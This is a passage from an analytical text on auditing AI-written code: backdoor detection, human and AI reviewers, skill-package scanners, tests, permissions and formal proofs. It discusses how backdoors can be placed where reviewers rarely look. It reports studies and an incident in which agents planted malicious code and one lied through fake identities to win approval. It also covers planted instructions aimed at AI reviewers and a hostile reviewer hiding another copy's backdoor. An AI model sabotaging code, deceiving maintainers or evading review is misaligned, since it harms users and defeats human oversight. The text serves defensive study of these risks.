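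## Finding flaws that were hidden on purpose

Premise 5 is that readers notice flaws that someone tried to hide from them. The main example is a backdoor, which is behaviour that an author deliberately adds to code, restricts to particular conditions and tries to hide.

All three parts of the definition matter. The flaw in Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks` has a trigger and is easy to miss, but GPT-4 presumably introduced it by accident. The imagined function `clearArea` can demolish a village, but anyone who reads the code can see that. A function that sends private data to a stranger every time it runs is malicious but has no trigger, so a test that records network traffic would expose it. If the function sent the data only on one day of the year, the test would have to run on that day. A reader doesn't have to wait for the condition to occur, which is the best reason to hope that reading will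 find backdoors that testing misses.

A reviewer usually can't tell from the code whether a flaw was deliberate. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, once planted a flaw in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) writes that the flaw would be called a "bug" if it were an accident, but should be called a "Trojan horse" because it was deliberate. The reviewer should reject the code either way. If the flaw was an accident, it makes sense to search for the same mistake elsewhere, but if it was deliberate, the reviewer has to distrust everything by the same author, including code that has already passed review.

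When the author is a language model, it is even harder to say what "on purpose" means. Experimenters can avoid the question by testing whether the model can supply an input that triggers the flaw, which it usually can't if the flaw was an honest mistake. In one experiment described below, a program counted as backdoored if the model that wrote it could supply an input that the program answered wrongly.

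### Why detection rates for accidents don't carry over

Accidental flaws can be anywhere in the code, but someone hiding a flaw can put it where reviewers are least likely to notice it. The detection rate for accidental flaws is an average over easy and difficult places, while the rate for deliberate flaws may be close to the rate in the most difficult places.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the flaws in half of a library, 60% in another two-fifths, and 5% in the last tenth, which uses a file format the reviewer doesn't know. If accidental flaws are spread evenly, the reviewer catches about 70% of them. An adversary who knows about the weak spot will put a backdoor there, and the reviewer will have a 5% chance of catching it. Detection rates varied widely between flaws in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, so the spread in this example isn't extreme.

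An adversary can also exploit how reviewers choose what to read. Suppose a library has 100 functions, the reviewer has time to read 50, and reading a function catches 60% of its flaws. Past experience suggests that 80% of accidental flaws are in the 50 riskiest functions. The adversary knows how the reviewer plans to choose functions but, if the choice is random, doesn't know which ones will be picked.

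| What the reviewer reads | Accidental flaws caught | Chance of catching a backdoor in the least-read part |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 riskiest functions | 48% | 0% |
| A random 40 of the 50 riskiest and a random 10 of the others | 41% | 12% |
| A random 50 of all 100 | 30% | 30% |

The reading plan that catches the most accidental flaws gives no protection against an adversary who knows the plan, because the adversary can put a backdoor in the low-risk functions that go unread. Moving a fifth of the reading time to those functions lowers the detection rate for accidental flaws by 7 percentage points, but then no function is certain to go unread. The last column is probably too optimistic, because a backdoor is also harder to recognise than an accidental flaw when the reviewer does read it.

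Review is more useful against an author who keeps trying. If reviewers have an independent 12% chance of catching each backdoor, an agent that plants ten has a 72% chance of being caught at least once. One discovery may lead the developer to shut the agent down and check all its work. But an agent that kept planting backdoors until it was caught would get about seven through on average, so review offers little protection if one of them can do irreversible damage.

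Detection rates for backdoors are also harder to measure, because results from a test with planted flaws apply to a real adversary only if the planted flaws are as well hidden as the adversary's would be. If the model that writes the agent's code hides flaws better than the people who set the test do, the measured rate will be too high.

### Code that is obscure for innocent reasons

Agents can write tangled code because nothing rewards clarity, so code that is hard to follow isn't necessarily a sign of sabotage. Voyager's critic, for example, never reads the code, so a tangled function that works enters the library as easily as a clear one.

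Suppose one function in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and 80% of backdoored functions are hard to follow, compared with 20% of the rest. Then only about one in 250 hard-to-follow functions contains a backdoor. A reviewer who flagged only hard-to-follow functions would also miss the backdoors in plain code, and a skilled adversary could write plainly to avoid suspicion.

Obscure code is a problem even when nobody meant to obscure it, because an adversary can hide things in it. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used package for compressing data. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* afterwards raised several questions, including how to get better review of code that "makes eyes glaze over" and why projects still rely on old build systems that almost nobody understands. Those systems probably became obscure through age and neglect.

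A developer can therefore reject any function that a reviewer can't follow and have it rewritten, without working out why it is obscure. This is easier when the author is an agent than when it is a colleague who spent a week on the code. In the Bun translation, Sumner's rule against workarounds that needed a paragraph of explanation was a version of this. However, such a rule can't stop a backdoor in code that looks simple, and if the model that wrote the first version is hostile, it shouldn't do the rewrite.

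### How well people find backdoors when they are looking for them

In a 2025 pilot, 11 people recruited through AI safety organisations each judged whether 20 short programs contained a backdoor. The pilot imitated an arrangement in which a weaker, trusted model scores the work of a stronger, untrusted one and sends the most suspicious code to a person. The participants were told that about half of the programs contained a backdoor, and there was a cash prize for the most accurate. They had 90 seconds per program, enough to read five lines at the speed of 200 lines an hour used earlier.

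The median participant was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini, a weak language model, could reach 69% alone. That figure assumes the best cut-off for its suspicion scores, which nobody would know in advance, so the model would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

For a random selection of the programs, participants also saw the model's comments on the code. The comments did not improve the median participant's overall accuracy. But on the ten backdoored programs that the researcher considered hardest, the median detection rate was about 16% without the comments and about 36% with them. These two figures are based on at most 110 judgements in total, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

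One of the two most accurate participants said he hadn't read most of the problem descriptions or tried to understand the code. He looked for anything odd on the surface and checked the model's summary when there was one. He thought he would have done no better than chance on flaws that could be found only by understanding the problem. Years of software experience made little difference, but people who had never used C++, the language of the programs, barely beat chance.

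The pilot therefore measured how well people can skim. The researcher who ran it calls the time limit a flaw and expects people with plenty of time to be almost perfect at finding backdoors written by models, but the pilot didn't test this.

In an older classroom exercise, graduate students in a computer security course worked in pairs to hide flaws in a voting program of about 2,000 lines. Two other pairs then audited each altered version. Each pair had a week to examine two versions and could not compare them directly with the original. Both auditing pairs found about two-thirds of the hidden flaws, and only one flaw went unnoticed by both. In some other cases, the auditors found the suspicious code but misjudged what it would do.

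These results are much better than the pilot's. But the students already knew the original program, its code was clean and well commented, and they could be sure that someone had tampered with it. The method is also slow. At the students' part-time pace, one team would need about seven and a half years to go through Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust twice.

### When the developer's assistant is the saboteur

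Developers who work with an agent every day don't usually audit it for sabotage. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study for the machine learning conference ICML, over 100 developers worked on a programming task for about five hours with an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers had given the agent a hidden side task that involved inserting malicious code. The study reports that 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. Based on the participants' feedback, it attributes this to very little code review, the agent's plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agent.

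In one condition, a safety monitor warned participants about the malicious code. The monitor made sabotage less likely to succeed, but 56% of the participants still accepted the code. Subtracting this figure from the 94% wouldn't give the monitor's effect, because the two percentages measure different things. A developer can notice that something is wrong and accept the code anyway. The study's abstract also doesn't state how many people worked with the monitor or whether the 94% includes them.

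The 94% figure is strong evidence of how people ordinarily work, but much weaker evidence of how well they can audit code. Participants may have missed flaws more because they read little of the code than because they read it badly. If so, they would have missed most flaws, hidden or not. A reviewer paid to spend the same five hours looking for sabotage might do far better.

That explanation fits the 56% less well, because those participants were warned. In a 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, a short request to look for security problems helped reviewers a great deal, so people can respond well to being told what to look for. But a developer interrupted by a warning during a long task weighs it against the wish to finish and the agent's own account of what the code does. A monitor could instead block flagged code until a second person approves it. That wouldn't depend on the developer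 taking the warning seriously, but every false alarm would take up someone else's time.

The researchers told the agents to attempt sabotage, so the study doesn't show how often agents would do so unprompted. But it is unusual in testing human reviewers. Most other experiments on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they try to cause harm, have used AI reviewers.

### Two attacks on public projects

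Anyone could read the source code of XZ Utils, which one person maintained for years in his own time. According to LWN, an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent at least two years gaining a position of trust in the project. Other accounts, widely thought to be fake, criticised the maintainer for being slow and pushed him to accept help. The attacker eventually got permission to change the code and added a backdoor that would have let an outsider run commands on affected servers. The backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux before anyone noticed it.

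Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed the backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that logins on his test systems were using a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors. A login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3, and he traced the delay to XZ.

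LWN describes two common reactions to the discovery, that it proved open development works and that incredible luck had saved the world. LWN argues that both can be true, because Freund was lucky to see the symptoms but also had the skill and access to find their cause. Open code helped him explain the strange behaviour once he had seen it, but there is no sign that anyone would have found the backdoor by reading the code. If the attacker had made the backdoor faster, there might have been no delay to investigate.

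The XZ case also weakens the hopeful finding from Chromium OS that reviewers were better at catching flaws in code by people they had often worked with. Jia Tan used the same kind of familiarity to get malicious code into the project.

In July 2026, the maintainer of a public software project stopped an attack by an AI agent by refusing to approve its malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing agents on a simulated computer network, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This case was the most serious. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, submitted the code, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve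 it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task. Anthropic has since described the model's behaviour as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts how a student named Sinan Can Demir helped the maintainer by posting the warning that the proposed change was malicious. The agent denied it, and used a second account it had created to claim that it had reviewed the change independently and found it useful. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, so he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request.

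Demir was there by chance. After more than 20 failed internship applications, he was looking for projects to contribute to so that he could improve his résumé, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters interview. He told Reuters he had assumed he was arguing with a human because the other side was clearly lying.

An author who wants a flaw to go unnoticed can try to influence the reviewers as well as disguise the code. The second account looked independent but came from the same agent, so counting opinions would have favoured the attacker by two to one. Demir settled the matter by running the code, so he didn't have to trust anyone's opinion. A developer reviewing an agent's skill library should likewise be wary of relying on the agent's explanation of a suspicious function.

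AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also warns that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and doesn't know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. The malicious code was meant for somebody else's project, where strangers could see it, but there may be no outsiders to see a function that an agent adds to its own library.

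Neither XZ nor the AISI incident provides a detection rate. Both are known because someone caught them, and an attack that nobody noticed would not be on record. LWN makes a similar point when it says that there have been few attempts of this kind in major free software projects, at least that anyone has detected.

### Clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean program

A reviewer can understand every line of a program's source code and still be wrong about what the computer will do. For example, part of the XZ backdoor was in the packages that the project released but not in its public source code, so someone who read only the public source would have missed that part.

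Thompson had described a more general form of the problem forty years earlier. Other programs have to translate most source code before a computer can run it. If somebody has tampered with the translator, it can add a backdoor to a program whose source is clean. The translator's own source can also be clean, so reading that doesn't help either. Thompson concludes that no amount of scrutiny of source code will protect people from using code they can't trust. A PhD dissertation has since described a countermeasure to his particular attack, but a reviewer who reads only the source is still trusting everything that translates and runs it.

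For an agent's skill library, that includes the language's interpreter, any outside libraries and the basic operations that the skills call. If someone changed Voyager's `mineBlock`, every skill that uses it could behave differently even though their text hadn't changed. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping these components where the agent can't edit them and by checking that the version in use is the one reviewers read. This is harder when the agent is allowed to rewrite the program that runs it.

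Thompson suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting a claim that it contains no Trojan horses. The attacker in the XZ case earned that trust through two years of apparently useful work. A language model can also write thousands of sound functions before it writes a harmful one, so a good record is limited evidence of what it will do when the stakes or circumstances change.

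## Checking code with AI reviewers, tests and proofs

People read code slowly and miss many of its flaws. A language model can read a thousand functions overnight, so it might do the reading that people can't. In 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, Agarwal and colleagues found some practitioners who would hand the whole job to AI and others who fear that developers would then stop understanding their own software.

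### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review. He makes three main claims:

1. Agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost. The goals are to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing.
2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People approve plausible code without real scrutiny, and the queue grows as the agents get faster.
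3. Human review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, while fewer and fewer defects escape the agents.

Under his proposal, an independent agent would review each change. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and anything the agents flagged as uncertain.

The second claim fits much of the evidence on human readers, who often miss common flaws and can't keep up with the volume of code. But it shows only that human review is weak. Agents could be just as weak, so the case depends on the first claim. The third claim also depends on the first, because human review becomes less valuable only if agents catch what people would have caught.

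Monperrus offers no new experiment to support the first claim. He relies partly on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and says that the best agents resolve more than 80% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the curated version, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Even a sound score would be indirect evidence about review, because a SWE-bench agent starts with a description of the bug, whereas a reviewer has to notice that there is one. His evidence about review itself comes mainly from 2022 and 2023 papers on earlier models.

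He answers five objections. The first is that a model may silently approve a defective change when an unsure person would have spoken up. He proposes requiring several independent agents to all agree before approval, and training them to report how confident they are. The second is that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, so he recommends specialised security models. The third is that an attacker can put instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and he accepts that nobody has fully solved this. The other two concern architecture and ethics, which he thinks belong in design reviews, requirements and monitoring after release.

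These answers leave a gap, because people see a routine change only if an agent flags it as uncertain. The most dangerous misses are the ones no agent flags, so no person sees them either. How often that happens has to be measured.

### What AI reviewers find

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of the 88,011 that AI reviewers suggested.

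The agents made so many more suggestions than people did that, at these rates, developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. Of the suggestions about defects, developers adopted about 5,500 from agents and about 330 from people. The second number understates people's contribution because the researchers counted only explicit replacements, and people often point out a problem without writing the replacement code. The agents evidently found many things worth fixing, but developers also had to read or ignore about 27,500 agent suggestions about defects that they didn't adopt.

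Adoption also doesn't measure accuracy, since a developer can ignore good advice or accept bad advice. A better test is whether AI reviewers find known bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took 174 bugs that developers had eventually fixed, traced each to the change that introduced it, and had AI systems review that change. They used only bugs that a model had judged noticeable from the code.

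The two best systems, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, each found about a third of the bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that liked its comments could easily overestimate how many bugs it would catch. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and shouldn't decide by themselves whether to accept a change.

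A detection rate of a third is low, but human reviewers wouldn't necessarily do better, since every one of these bugs had already got past whatever review the project used at the time. An AI reviewer that catches a third of them would be a valuable addition to that review. However, the bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the detection rate.

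The benchmark can't give a false-alarm rate, because a comment about something other than the known bug may be correct. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both detection and false-alarm rates on short Python functions written by one of Anthropic's smaller models. All the functions had passed the tests that model could see, but 110 failed a larger set of hidden tests. Dong compared these with 150 functions that passed both sets. An OpenAI model read each function eight times, and Dong counted a function as flagged if the model recommended blocking it at least once. The OpenAI model flagged 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones.

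Suppose an agent's library has 1,000 functions that passed their tests, and 20 of them are defective. At those rates, the auditor would catch 6 of the defective functions and raise about 157 false alarms, so only one flag in 27 would point to a real defect. The detection rate is low partly because the tests had already removed the easy cases, but a skill library like Voyager's also contains only functions that have passed their tests.

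GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, did somewhat better in the same study, flagging 32.7% of the defective functions and 10.7% of the correct ones after four readings. How the auditor reports its findings can matter more than which model it is. A stronger Anthropic model recommended blocking only 3.6% of the defective functions. When Dong counted any criticism as a flag, the same model flagged 59.1% of them but also 34.0% of the correct ones, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

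Instructions also affect how many flaws AI reviewers find, just as the human reviewers found far more when asked to look for security problems. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests didn't cover. In a single reading of 56 defective functions, the number flagged rose from 10 to 25. Flags on correct functions also seemed to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject code that meets its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make them do so more often.

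The first three groups of models that Dong tried missed 57 of the 110 defective functions in every reading. Two models later rated these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them the written task didn't determine the answer that the hidden tests expected. This judgement needs confirmation because it came from models, one of which had also run the research. If it is right, a better reader wouldn't have helped much, because nobody had written down what most of these functions were supposed to do.

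### When a second reviewer helps

Monperrus's main remedy for missed defects is to use several agents. As with human reviewers, this helps only if the agents miss different defects. If two reviewers each catch 60% of defects, they catch 84% between them when their misses are independent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but only 60% when they miss the same ones.

Most real cases fall in between. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of flaws and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a flaw with probability *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.5, both miss 28% of flaws, so the pair catches 72%.

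Repeated readings by one model are far from independent. In Dong's experiment, a single reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions on average, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%, but the model caught some of the same flaws repeatedly and missed others every time.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why this might also happen when one model writes the code and a related one reviews it. The models share much of their training, so the reviewer is likely to find the first model's mistakes plausible. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

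Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one of Anthropic's Claude models. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer instead of a different one. Song worked alone, and he excluded one set of baseline results because he couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. The experiment is modest evidence for mixing models, and it doesn't show that models from different companies make independent errors. Song cites a study of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found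 that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmarks, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Current practice is far from Monperrus's independent agent. In 928 of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent began by reviewing code submitted by an agent, and in 94% of those it was reviewing its own code. The researchers identified authors by their accounts, so they would have missed agent-written code that developers submitted under their own names. The true share could be different, but self-review is clearly common where both author and reviewer can be identified as agents.

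### Scanners for skill packages

Public marketplaces for agent skills are a real-world test of automated review. Several research groups and companies have built scanners that examine a skill's instructions and scripts before anyone installs it.

Many scanners compare what a skill is supposed to do with what its code does, because legitimate skills can also need dangerous operations. A skill that publishes a website needs the network, and a skill that tidies files needs to delete them. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill described as reading some files and running a fixed analysis, whose script also reads a secret access key and sends it to an outside address. The paper's scanner, SkillScope, finds such operations in the code, traces how data passes between them, and has a language model judge whether the description covers them.

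SkillScope flags skills whose code does more than their description says. In a test on 4,556 skills, people checked every skill and identified such a mismatch in 9.4% of them. SkillScope found 96.5% of these mismatches, and 84.8% of its flags were correct. Most of the mismatches needn't be malicious, since a skill's author can forget to mention something.

A scanner sometimes has to read a skill's instructions and code together to detect harm. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require the agent to run a backup script at the end. The script uploads the finished file to a stranger's server. Neither part looks suspicious alone, because the instruction resembles ordinary caution and many legitimate scripts upload files.

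In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared their own scanner, SkillLite, with several others. The table gives results on MalSkillBench, a large benchmark, and on a smaller set of skills from public registries that includes 157 confirmed malicious ones.

| Scanner | Detection, benchmark | False alarms, benchmark | Detection, public skills | False alarms, public skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
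| Cisco, fixed rules only | 26% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 91% | 46% | 82% | 26% |
| SkillWard | 61% | 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 91% | 23% | 87% | 17% |
| SkillLite | 87% | 5% | 74% | 5% |

Every scanner in the table detected a smaller share of the public skills than of the benchmark skills; SkillWard's detection rate, for example, fell from 61% to 7%. Scanners that used a language model tended to catch more but also raised more false alarms. Knowing a skill's purpose seems to matter a great deal. When Ou and colleagues removed the step in which SkillLite infers that purpose, its detection rate on a third benchmark fell from 96% to 29%. They ran the scanners on a small model that users could host themselves, so the scanners might do better with a larger one.

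Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Zhao and colleagues cite an audit by the company Koi Security that found 341 among 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, or about 12%. In a later collection of 66,157 skills from the same marketplace, they confirmed 627, or just under 1%. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. Their scanner flagged 620, and they confirmed 400 of these by hand, about 0.3% of the total. The last two figures are minimums, because nobody checked most of the skills that the scanners passed.

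If just under 1% of skills are malicious, 10,000 skills would include about 95 malicious ones. A scanner that performed as SkillLite did on the public skills would catch about 70 of them, miss 25, and wrongly flag about 475 other skills. A marketplace could have people examine the 545 flagged skills instead of all 10,000. But a user who installs whatever passes would still sometimes install a malicious skill.

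These figures mostly cover skills written by strangers, who may be trying to attack the agent's user, so they are weak evidence about the skills an agent writes for itself. Malicious skills may be much rarer among the latter, because an outside attacker could only influence them by manipulating the agent. Self-written skills are also harder to check by comparing their stated purpose with their behaviour, because the stated purpose may not come from an independent source. In Voyager's library, GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions by summarising the finished functions, so a faulty function could get a description that matched its fault.

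### Who checks the AI reviewer

A developer can test an AI reviewer, like a human one, by planting flaws in the code it reviews. The test is easier to run on a model, which can review thousands of planted flaws without getting tired or hearing about the test from colleagues. The developer should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

Someone still has to decide which flags are correct. Pereira and colleagues used three language models as judges, which agreed on which systems were better but not on how good they were. One judge matched the majority verdict of three experienced developers on 71.7% of a sample of 60 comments. The developers didn't agree much better with each other, so human judgement isn't a perfect standard. In part of Dong's study, the auditor flagged material that was supposed to be free of errors, and some of those flags turned out to be correct, which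 shows that a test set made by people can contain flaws they didn't plant.

AI reviewers are also much more vulnerable than human readers to instructions planted in the code they review. A comment could claim that the security team has already approved the next function and tell the reviewer to skip it. A person would find that suspicious, but a model might obey. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, who developed Tencent's scanner, therefore have it treat everything in the package as untrusted (*Securing the AI Agent*, 2026), which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

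Planted flaws also can't show that a reviewer is trustworthy, because a hostile reviewer could report every flaw it recognised as a test and leave out a backdoor written by another copy of itself. Using a weaker model that developers have more reason to trust avoids some of this danger, but that model will be worse at reading the code. Adding another model to check the reviewer raises the same problem with that model, unless the chain of checks ends in something other than a model's opinion.

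### Tests, static analysis and permissions

A test runs the code in a chosen situation and compares the result with the right answer. The fault in Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks` would show up in a single test that started with an empty inventory and a tree nearby. The tester wouldn't have to read the function, but would have to think of trying an empty inventory. A program can help by generating thousands of random starting situations.

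Random tests are good at finding common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault appears in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of triggering it. Whoever writes a backdoor can choose a much rarer trigger, such as a particular password. Tests also miss ordinary faults. In Dong's study, about one in ten of the programs the model wrote passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

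Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, a program could compare every item name in Voyager's library with Minecraft's list of items and reject `craftAcaciaAxe` before the agent tried to make an acacia axe. A more elaborate analysis can follow a value through the code and report if a password might reach a log file. These checks give the same answer every time, and text addressed to a reviewer doesn't influence them. But because of Rice's theorem, an analyser must miss some flaws, reject some sound code or leave some cases undecided.

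It also can't determine whether an operation suits the code's purpose. When Wang and colleagues removed the language model's reasoning from MalSkills and kept only the fixed rules for the final decision, false alarms on their benchmark rose from 5% to 49%.

Fixed checks and models can make up for each other's weaknesses. Dong tested both on scientific results in which a report, a results file and a record of the program's run should all contain the same numbers. The fixed check found all 49 cases in which the numbers differed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three, because it only compared the numbers with each other. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. An agent that invents a test result and copies it consistently into its notes would also pass the fixed check.

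Permissions reduce the harm a flaw can do, even if nobody finds it. If the presentation skill has no network access, its backup script can't upload anything, even if the reviewer approved it. The user only has to decide whether editing a presentation requires network access, which is much easier than reading the script. As with Voyager's lower-level operations, the limit works only if the code can't bypass it.

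Permissions are less useful when the task needs the same access as the attack. A skill that emails invoices has to be able to send email, so it could also send out a customer list. A narrower permission that allows messages only to addresses the user has approved would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the skill from sending an approved customer the wrong invoice. Blocking an action also leaves a clear record, which the developer can use to find functions that deserve a closer look. Blocking is better than relying on a warning, since more than half of the developers in one experiment accepted malicious code after a monitor had warned them about it.

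### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every situation, including those that nobody would think of testing. Somebody first writes a specification, which states in a precise notation what must be true after the code has run. A person or a model then writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

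Suppose an agent needs a function that throws away surplus cobblestone, a common building material in Minecraft, and keeps one full stack of 64 blocks. A first specification might have a single line:

- Afterwards, the character has at most 64 cobblestones.

A function that throws away all the cobblestone meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The author could rule it out by being more precise:

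- If the character had *c* cobblestones before, it has min(*c*, 64) afterwards.

Now the function has to keep the right number of cobblestones, but it could still throw away the character's diamond pickaxe. That takes another line:

- The number of every other item stays the same.

For example, a function could throw away *c* − 64 cobblestones if *c* is more than 64 and otherwise do nothing. The proof has two cases. If *c* is more than 64, the character ends up with *c* − (*c* − 64) = 64, which is min(*c*, 64). If *c* is 64 or less, the character still has *c*, which is also min(*c*, 64). The function never touches any other item, so the last line holds too. The proof covers every possible inventory, whereas a test covers one.

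The proof doesn't cover where the cobblestone lands, so the function could throw it into a neighbour's garden. It also relies on the assumption that throwing an item away removes it from the inventory for good. In Minecraft, a character who stays close to a dropped item picks it up again a couple of seconds later. The proof would still be valid, but the character could end up with more than 64 cobblestones because the proof's description of the game was wrong.

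The proof therefore guarantees only what the specification states, and only if its assumptions about the environment are true. An auditor has to read the two final lines and those assumptions, and trust the proof checker, but doesn't have to read the function. This helps most when the function is long or the agent keeps rewriting it. Each new version needs a new proof, but a machine can check it, and the specification stays the same. Code with a backdoor that broke the specification would have no valid proof, however well hidden the backdoor was.

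A proof doesn't reduce the auditor's work when the specification is as long as the code, or when nobody can write the specification. For example, "don't damage a house" requires a definition of a house. Dong's functions had a milder version of this problem, because many of the missed defects involved behaviour that the task description had left open. A proof could not have caught those defects until somebody decided what the right behaviour was.

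Models have become much better at producing verified code, but their success varies widely by language. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave models formal specifications and had them write both the code and the proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Stronger models have appeared since, so rates in late 2026 are probably higher, at least on small problems like these.

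These percentages measure how often models find proofs, not how often they detect flaws. When a model fails to find a proof, the developer knows and can try again, rewrite the function or leave it out of the library. But the developer gets no such signal when a reviewer misses a flaw.

Letting the model write the specification too would save more work, but it could write one that is easy to satisfy, such as the first line of the cobblestone example. It could also get the specification wrong by accident. On *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in Lean, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. The specification is therefore the text that most needs human review, preferably by someone who knows what the function is for.

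### Training models to write code that is easier to check

Developers could reward agents for output that a reader can check, as well as for results. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They also trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept, rewarding it for correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role.

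During training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model took part in the training. That is encouraging for code review, because a developer can't have people grade millions of functions. But the result may not carry over from short calculations to software, where a function may depend on many others.

The same people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Training against a verifier had taught the model to write wrong answers that also looked right to people. Rewarding an agent for code that reviewers accept could have the same effect if the reviewers can't tell good code from bad. It would be safer to reward properties that a machine can confirm, such as short functions, a restricted set of operations or a proof that the checker accepts.

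## Inspecting code compared with inspecting network weights

Even if code is hard to audit, it may still be much easier to audit than weights. Comparing Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks` with GPT-4 is weak evidence for this, because the function only makes planks, while GPT-4 wrote the function and can also translate Spanish or explain a tax rule. A small skill library would be easier to inspect than a large model in almost any notation.

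To compare code and network weights fairly, both must do the same job. Suppose an agent has worked out how to make an iron pickaxe. The developer could let it save the method as a function, or could train the model on the successful attempts until it could make the pickaxe without one. A person could read the function in a few minutes. Training would change weights in many parts of the network, with nothing to show which changes related to pickaxes. Code is clearly easier to inspect for this job, but nobody can make the same comparison for everything GPT-4 does, because nobody has written a readable program that does it all.

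If code is easier to inspect than network weights, the notation alone can't be the reason, because writing a model out as code wouldn't make it understandable. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and someone could turn it into a program with one multiplication on each line. Every line would be readable, but a full-time reader covering 200 lines an hour would need about 194,000 years to finish and still couldn't predict the model's next answer.

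### How much of the clarity comes from labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that people overrate the clarity of the traditional alternatives to neural networks. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Almost anyone can follow the diagram, but the labels play no part in the mathematics. With different labels, the same diagram could show the season affecting room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which affects the next day's productivity. With random strings as labels, the model would give the same answers but look far less interpretable.

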